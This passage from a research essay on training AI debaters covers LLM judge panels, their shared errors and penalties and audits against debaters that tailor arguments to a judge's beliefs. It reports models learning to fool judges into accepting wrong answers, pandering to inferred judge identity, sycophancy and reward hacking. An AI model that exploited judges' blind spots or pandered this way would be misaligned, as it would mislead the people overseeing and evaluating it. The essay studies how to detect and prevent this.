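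One suggestion in *Jury Learning* would backfire in debate training. In a hypothetical example, a news site's operator reserves four of the twelve jury seats for members of the group an article concerns, so articles on women's issues get more women on the jury. This makes sense for moderating comments, but in a debate it would let the debater infer the panel's make-up from the question. The debater in the earlier example learned to cite scripture on ethics questions in this way.

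Panels of people seem to help when they vote. In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges on claims about science and technology. With a weighted vote, the accuracy of human panels rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried.

Discussion was more worrying. In panels of similar judges, minority judges who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minority judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A question of value has no right answer to abandon, but a lone religious judge among secular ones could presumably yield too, so it seems wise to collect each judge's verdict before any discussion.

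### Panels of language models

Developers mostly use LLM judges, and panels of them looked promising at first. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, the usual judge at the time, with a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human raters was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, against 0.63 for GPT-4. The panel was also less inclined to favor answers from its own members' model families, and it cost less than a seventh as much to run. However, no model was being trained to please the panel, so the experiment only measured how judges behave when no one is trying to fool them.

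Later work found that the members of such panels make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, using examples that 100 people had labeled. A standard formula turns the average correlation between judges' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

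With *k* = 9 judges and *r* = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but even with access to the correct answers they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

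*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing pairs of responses were worth about 3.5 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict was weaker evidence than it looked. Switching model family, prompt or training seed didn't eliminate the judges' shared errors. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven LLM judges each refereed the same tournament between four debating models, and six produced identical rankings. The judges may have agreed because they recognized real skill, but either way, rotating them would have changed little.

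*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses the measure that best suits value questions. It scores a panel by how closely its votes match the split in people's labels, for example 60%, 30% and 10% over three options, rather than by agreement with a single right label. On three language tasks, 32 models matched the split about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would have. Four people would be a cheaper panel than 32 models for a developer who wants to know how the public divides on assisted dying.

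Choosing panel members carefully helps a little. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced at most two of the most accurate models with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd but made different mistakes. Their measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose slightly.

### A blind spot that three model families share

A panel's shared mistakes matter more when a model is training to exploit them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer grade-school math problems without showing much reasoning, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the ones it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

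Zhou then tested whether more varied judges would have caught this, and they mostly did not. A Llama judge not used in training accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after it, while a Gemma judge's rate rose from 76% to 92%. A panel of judges from all three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though it accepted an answer only when every member did.

Zhou's explanation is that judges without an answer key all score roughly how plausible an answer looks. As an invented example, suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. Because they are fooled by the same half, all three accept 36.5% of them. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible,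 that rises to 73%. Zhou proves that no voting rule avoids this problem if a vote to accept never counts against an answer.

Using the unanimous panel as the training reward was worse still. The panel accepted 73% of wrong answers after training, up from 41%. A larger Qwen judge that was not used in training went from 56% to 85%, so the model had learned errors that also worked outside the panel.

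This is one of two good tests of whether a model trained against some judges can fool others. In the other, by Wang, errors learned against the larger judges carried over better to other judges than those learned against the weakest. This is perhaps because weak judges have crude quirks, which rotation would expose, while a model facing better judges, or several at once, has to learn mistakes that are convincing in general.

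Zhou had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem, and the smallest judge Zhou tested on programming tasks did worse with it.

This is hard to apply to assisted dying. A judge that commits to a verdict before reading the debate, then accepts whichever side matches it, is only voting for its prior belief. Zhou suggests that for open-ended questions judges could commit to criteria instead. For example, a judge might write down, before reading anything, that the main question is whether safeguards protect people under pressure. The debaters should not see this, since they would then know exactly what to argue.

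Neither Zhou nor Wang used an opposing debater, who might have pointed out the mistakes. An opponent slows the decay but doesn't stop it. In Google DeepMind's debates, Kenton and colleagues found that a weakened judge started out worse than a normal judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and its ability declined about as fast, even when only the weakened judge saw an extra rebuttal.

A developer who trains debaters against a rotating pool will probably want to check the result with judges not used in training. On mathematics, Zhou's unused judge also became more and more satisfied with wrong answers, and only the answer key showed that they were wrong. Assisted dying has no answer key, so the judges used for checking should be people with values that the training pool lacked.

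## Penalizing arguments that change with the judge

Some cues about the judge will reach a debater however carefully a developer hides and rotates the judges. An audience-invariance penalty discourages the debater from using these cues. During training, the developer has the debater argue the same side of the same question for two different judges and lowers its reward if the arguments differ. Nobody appears to have trained a debater this way, but researchers have tried the main parts of the method on text classifiers and chatbots.

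### How the penalty works

Fix a question *q* and a side *s*. Let *d* be the description of the actual judge, and let *d′* be the same description with one trait changed, say from "practicing Catholic, retired teacher" to "not religious, retired teacher". The debater's policy, π, gives the probability of every speech it might write. The penalized reward is

reward = W − λ × D(π(· | q, s, d), π(· | q, s, d′))

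W is 1 if the judge picks the debater's side and 0 otherwise. D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and λ is the multiplier that sets the penalty for a given distance. Nobody can list every possible speech, so the developer has to estimate D from samples.

1. Draw a question, a side and a judge, and write the altered description.
2. Have the debater write several speeches for each description.
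3. Measure how much speeches for different judges differ on average, and how much speeches for the same judge differ.
4. Subtract the second average from the first to get D.
5. Show the real judge one of the speeches written for them, finish the debate, and record the verdict.
6. Subtract λD from the reward and update the debater.

The subtraction in step 4 matters because a language model rarely writes the same speech twice. Without the subtraction, the debater would be penalized for this ordinary variation and could avoid the penalty by memorizing one speech per question.

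The penalty breaks the rule that the winner gains what the loser loses. The developer can restore the rule by adding each debater's penalty to its opponent's reward.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the standard training objective, which subtracts from the reward a measure of the distance between the model in training and the original model. This keeps the debater close to its original behavior, including any existing habit of adapting to people. The audience-invariance penalty instead compares the debater's behavior in front of one judge with its behavior in front of another.

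### How large the multiplier should be

Suppose the debater knows the judge's outlook and uses the matching appeal, compassion or autonomy, in a share *t* of its speeches. It argues from the evidence on safeguards in the rest. With the invented win rates from earlier, it wins 0.6 + 0.2*t* of its debates. Count two speeches as 1 apart if their main reasons differ and 0 apart if they match. Speeches for different judges then differ with probability 1 − (1 − *t*)², and speeches for the same judge with probability 2*t*(1 − *t*). The difference is *t*², so

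average reward = 0.6 + 0.2*t* − λ*t*²

This is highest when *t* = 0.1 ÷ λ, or when *t* = 1 if λ is below 0.1.

| λ | Share of speeches tailored | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 100% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 62% |

No multiplier removes tailoring completely, because the first few tailored speeches add almost nothing to the penalty. With total variation distance, by contrast, the penalty is proportional to *t*, so any λ above 0.2 stops the tailoring and any λ below 0.2 leaves all of it. To choose λ, the developer would have to know how much tailoring is worth, which varies from question to question.

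*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes an untested penalty for chatbots that mirror their users' emotions. It applies only when the similarity between the chatbot's emotional tone and the user's exceeds a suggested threshold of 0.3. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 on D would let the debater tailor 55% of its speeches without penalty.

The right multiplier can differ greatly between distance measures. When a Google DeepMind team trained models to ignore misleading cues, it used a weight of 1 for differences in the models' outputs and 0.0001 for differences in their internal states. The practical approach is to raise the multiplier until a separate test no longer detects tailoring, or until the debater starts to argue badly.

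### Which differences should count

The four invented speeches below all argue for permitting assisted dying.

| Judge | Speech |
|---|---|
| Layperson | "Two doctors, each on their own, must find that the patient is dying and asks freely. The patient then has two weeks to change their mind." |
| Nurse | "Two independent physicians must certify a terminal prognosis and voluntary consent. A waiting period of fourteen days allows the applicant to withdraw." |
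| Religious | "Faith calls us to stay with the dying and to relieve their pain. A law that lets a patient ask for release answers that call." |
| Secular | "A patient who is dying should decide how to die. A law that forbids this takes the decision away from the person whose life it is." |

The speeches for the layperson and the nurse differ only in wording, while those for the religious and the secular judge give different reasons. A simple measure of shared words rates the harmless first pair as slightly further apart, because its speeches share 5 of their 38 distinct words, while those in the second pair share 7 of 38.

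| What the distance compares | Layperson and nurse | Religious and secular |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Reasons given | 0 | 1 |
| Factual claims | 0 | 0 |
| Omissions, from a fixed list of points | 0 | 0 |
| Side chosen | 0 | 0 |

Comparing factual claims catches a debater that gives different statistics to different judges, but the last two speeches contain nothing a fact-checker could test. Comparing what they omit doesn't catch them either, because both leave out the safeguards and the risk of pressure on patients. Omissions therefore need a separate penalty, measured against what a strong opponent would have raised, that applies even when a debater leaves out the same things for every judge.

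The side chosen matters only for debaters that pick their own, as the models did for Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025).

Of these five, the reasons given are the best thing to penalize, but they have to be labeled. The 2025 experiment used 12 general principles, such as "Do not deceive", to classify its moral dilemmas. As a starting point, a language model could tag each speech with the principles it appeals to. A debater in training would look for ways to fool the tagger, just as it does with the judge.

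Wording and reasons may also be hard to separate. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) mathematically models an output as a style and a line of reasoning. A persona in the prompt directly affects only the style, but the style then affects the reasoning. If debaters work similarly, a description of the judge could change a debater's reasons by changing its tone. For example, a debater that switches to plain language for a layperson may drop complication rates because they are hard to explain plainly.

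### Results from classifiers and chatbots

The closest precedent comes from work on a classifier that scores internet comments for toxicity. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found that it gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They added a term to the training loss equal to λ times the gap between a comment's score and its score with another identity word swapped in. With λ at 5, the average gap on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002. The classifier's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones hardly changed, but it missed more of the toxic comments that mentioned an identity.

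For a classifier that produces one number, the distance between two outputs is their difference. For written reasoning, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) avoided having to measure a distance in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer multiple-choice questions and explain its reasoning. Then they added a hint that the user favored a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to produce its original reasoning despite the hint. Before training, a hint toward a wrong answer made the model choose that answer 23 percentage points more often. After training, the increase was 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own answers without hints.

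A developer could train a debater the same way, by having it write a speech with no judge description and then training it to write the same speech when given one. This would hold the wording fixed as well as the reasons. On one test, training cut the share of GPT-3.5's answers whose reasoning followed the hint but was still logically coherent from 27.2% to 15.1%. This result is especially relevant to tailoring because a reader would have noticed nothing wrong with those answers.

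*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), by the Google DeepMind team mentioned above, compares this method with one that acts on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The second method gives the model a prompt with and without the cue, and trains its activations on the text that both prompts share to match those from the prompt without the cue. The table shows how often each model avoided picking a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

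| Model | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The models' scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than three points. Matching outputs had a larger side effect when the team used the same methods to make Gemini resist disguised harmful requests. On one set of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. A debater might similarly learn to ignore too much, such as a judge's request for a simpler explanation.

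These methods need matched pairs of prompts, but data from real judges doesn't come in matched pairs. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal as a predictor whose output would stay the same if only the irrelevant trait had been different. When they can't observe that alternative, they penalize differences in the predictor's output between groups of real examples. One version of the penalty compares the groups as a whole, and the other compares only examples with the same correct label.

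Which version of the penalty works depends on how the data arose. On product reviews in which researchers had planted an irrelevant signal, the right version cut the share of predictions that flipped with the signal to 1.4%. The wrong version reached 2.8% at best and greatly reduced accuracy. On another set of reviews, it made the model more sensitive to the trait it was meant to ignore. The same mistake is easy to make with debaters. Ruth, the devout labeler, judged mostly ethics debates, so comparing all speeches written for her with all those written for Ben would penalize the debater for discussing ethics differently from history. The penalty has to compare only speeches that argue the same side of the same question.

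Another option is to train a second model to guess the judge's outlook from the speech, and reward the debater when the guess is wrong. If the two outlooks are equally common and the guesser has accuracy *a*, the total variation distance between the speeches written for each is at least 2*a* − 1. As with blinding, a weak guesser will make the difference look too small. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran into this problem when they trained networks to classify tweets without encoding the writer's race, gender or age. The accuracy of the guesser used in training fell to about 50%, which is chance, but new guessers trained afterwards on the same networks were right 56% to 63% of the time. Training against five guessers at once lowered that accuracy to 54.8% in the best case. Multiplying the penalty by 5 left one of the networks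 unable to do its main task.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, offer a measure that needs neither a second model nor a right answer. They appended a remark such as "I'm certain" to a question, leaning either toward or away from yes, and compared the answers:

S = log₁₀(P(yes | user leans toward yes) ÷ P(yes | user leans away))

Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.64 on 500 contested questions from debate sites, which corresponds to saying yes about four times as often when the user leaned toward yes. For debaters, the developer could measure how often the model gives a particular reason instead of how often it says yes. If a debater appealed to compassion in 60% of speeches for religious judges and 15% of those for secular judges, its score would be 0.60.

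The same work tested a fix that requires no training, a prompt with ten worked examples in which a model first considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. With users who sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. A check found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence. Debaters rewarded for winning would have an incentive to unlearn this habit, so the prompt is more promising for generating training examples than as a safeguard.

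### What the penalty would miss or damage

The penalty could discourage helpful tailoring before it discourages pandering. In the example with D = *t*², the debater does best when the share of its speeches that it tailors equals the gain from tailoring divided by 2λ. At λ = 0.2, an appeal to faith that gains 20 points still appears in half of the debater's speeches, while clinical detail for a nurse that gains 5 points appears in only one in eight. It helps to penalize changes in reasons but not in wording, and to penalize tailoring to a judge's religion or politics but never to their expertise.

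Such exemptions may not hold, though. Garg and colleagues recognized that some swaps should change the score, since "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" isn't. They applied the penalty only to harmless comments, where such cases should be rare. But swapping identity words then had almost no effect on the scores of toxic comments either, with the gap falling from 0.241 to 0.029. A debater trained not to react to a judge's religion might likewise stop reacting to a judge's expertise. A developer can check for this by comparing the arguments the trained debater gives a nurse and a layperson.

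The debater could also give every judge the same reasons but change the emphasis. A speech for the religious judge might spend 70% of its words on compassion, 20% on safeguards and 10% on autonomy, and the one for the secular judge might swap the shares for compassion and autonomy. A distance that compares lists of reasons would be 0. One that compares shares of words would be 0.6, so it would detect this tactic, but it would miss others, such as putting the favored reason last or telling a vivid story about it.

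The penalty also covers only the traits that someone thought to vary. Garg and colleagues trained on 35 identity words and tested on 12 others, where the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. Chua and colleagues had more success. Training on one kind of hint reduced the effect of eight other biases from 43 points to 27 on average, though the effect of the order of two options hardly changed. They suggest that this bias was harder to train away because the prompt contained no biasing text to ignore. Debate has similar cues, such as a topic that usually goes to one judge.

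Varying how a cue appears seems to help. The other biases fell by 37% with 64 paraphrases of the hint and by 20% with a single phrasing. A developer should therefore reveal the judge's religion in many ways, including through remarks like the one about a grandmother's life being "a blessing". The swap should not change what the judge is asking. A judge who wants to know whether a life is ours to end needs an answer to that, and a debater trained to give everyone the same speech would not give one.

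The most serious gap is that a debater can avoid the penalty by pandering to the typical judge in every speech. In the pool that is 70% religious, always appealing to faith still beats citing the evidence on safeguards, and it incurs no penalty because D is 0. Raising the multiplier would push the debater further toward this strategy.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, found something similar. They trained models to misbehave in various ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In models they had made sycophantic, training to match outputs raised sycophancy by an average of 10.0 percentage points, and training to match activations raised it by 18.8. Both methods cut reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) by about 50 points.

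Their explanation is that the sycophantic models were already agreeable on the prompts used as the standard. Irpan and colleagues had started from models that mostly behaved well without the cue, and they warn that their method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. A developer whose standard is the speech a debater gives without a judge description therefore has to check that this speech isn't already written for an imagined believer. Balancing the judge pool before adding the penalty removes the reward for such pandering, at least for the traits the developer has balanced.

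### Showing each speech to other judges

It takes less work to leave the training unchanged and audit its results. In a swapped-judge audit, the developer shows speeches written for one kind of judge to judges of another kind. With the win rates from the running example, a debater that always tailors would produce the following results.

| Speech written for | Religious judges | Secular judges |
|---|---|---|
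| A religious judge | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A secular judge | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The debater's home advantage is its average win rate with the intended judges minus its average with the others, which is 0.5 here. If secular judges favor assisted dying more, both numbers in their column rise by the same amount and the home advantage doesn't change. The audit can therefore distinguish tailoring from honest disagreement between judges.

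An audit would need about 200 verdicts for each of the four combinations to reliably detect a home advantage of 10 points, and about 20,000 for each to detect an advantage of 1 point. To check whether the debater reacts to having any description at all, the developer can add some speeches written with no judge description and others written with an irrelevant one, much as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with chatbots and user profiles.

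The audit measures effects on judges, so a debater can't evade it by shifting emphasis or telling a moving story. But it can't distinguish accommodation from pandering. A speech full of drug doses also does better with nurses, so someone has to read the speeches behind a large home advantage. The audit also finds no home advantage for a debater that appeals to faith with every judge. The only sign of this is a wide gap between the two columns, which honest disagreement can also produce.

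Carro and colleagues came close to this design in 2026, when they showed the same debates to people with opposite beliefs. Each person judged only one debate. That would also suit an audit, since judges who saw both versions of a speech would guess its purpose. Replacing these people with language models is risky because an audit could reach different conclusions depending on the model. In a version of the study without planted beliefs, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

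The opponent could do some of this work during the debate. If the developer gives it the speech its rival wrote for the other kind of judge, it can point out that the rival argued from autonomy there and never mentioned faith. An extra turn for this might help, as a rebuttal did when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. But an opponent rewarded for winning would also make the accusation over harmless differences.

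The audit is the better place to start. A developer could add the penalty only for traits where the audit finds a home advantage, then repeat the audit on traits the penalty didn't cover.
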